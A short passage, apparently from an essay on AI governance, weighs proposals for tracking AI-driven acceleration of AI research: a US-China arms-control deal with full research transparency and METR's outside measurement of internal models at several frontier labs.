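The most radical proposal is in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which outlines an arms-control deal between the United States and China. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. This would settle most disputes about what is speeding up research, but companies would have to give up the secrets that Anthropic's redactions protect.

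Outside measurement at several companies is more practical and has a precedent. In 2025 METR advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR then got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. Repeating the Anthropic assessment at the other three, with the same method and baseline, would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic.
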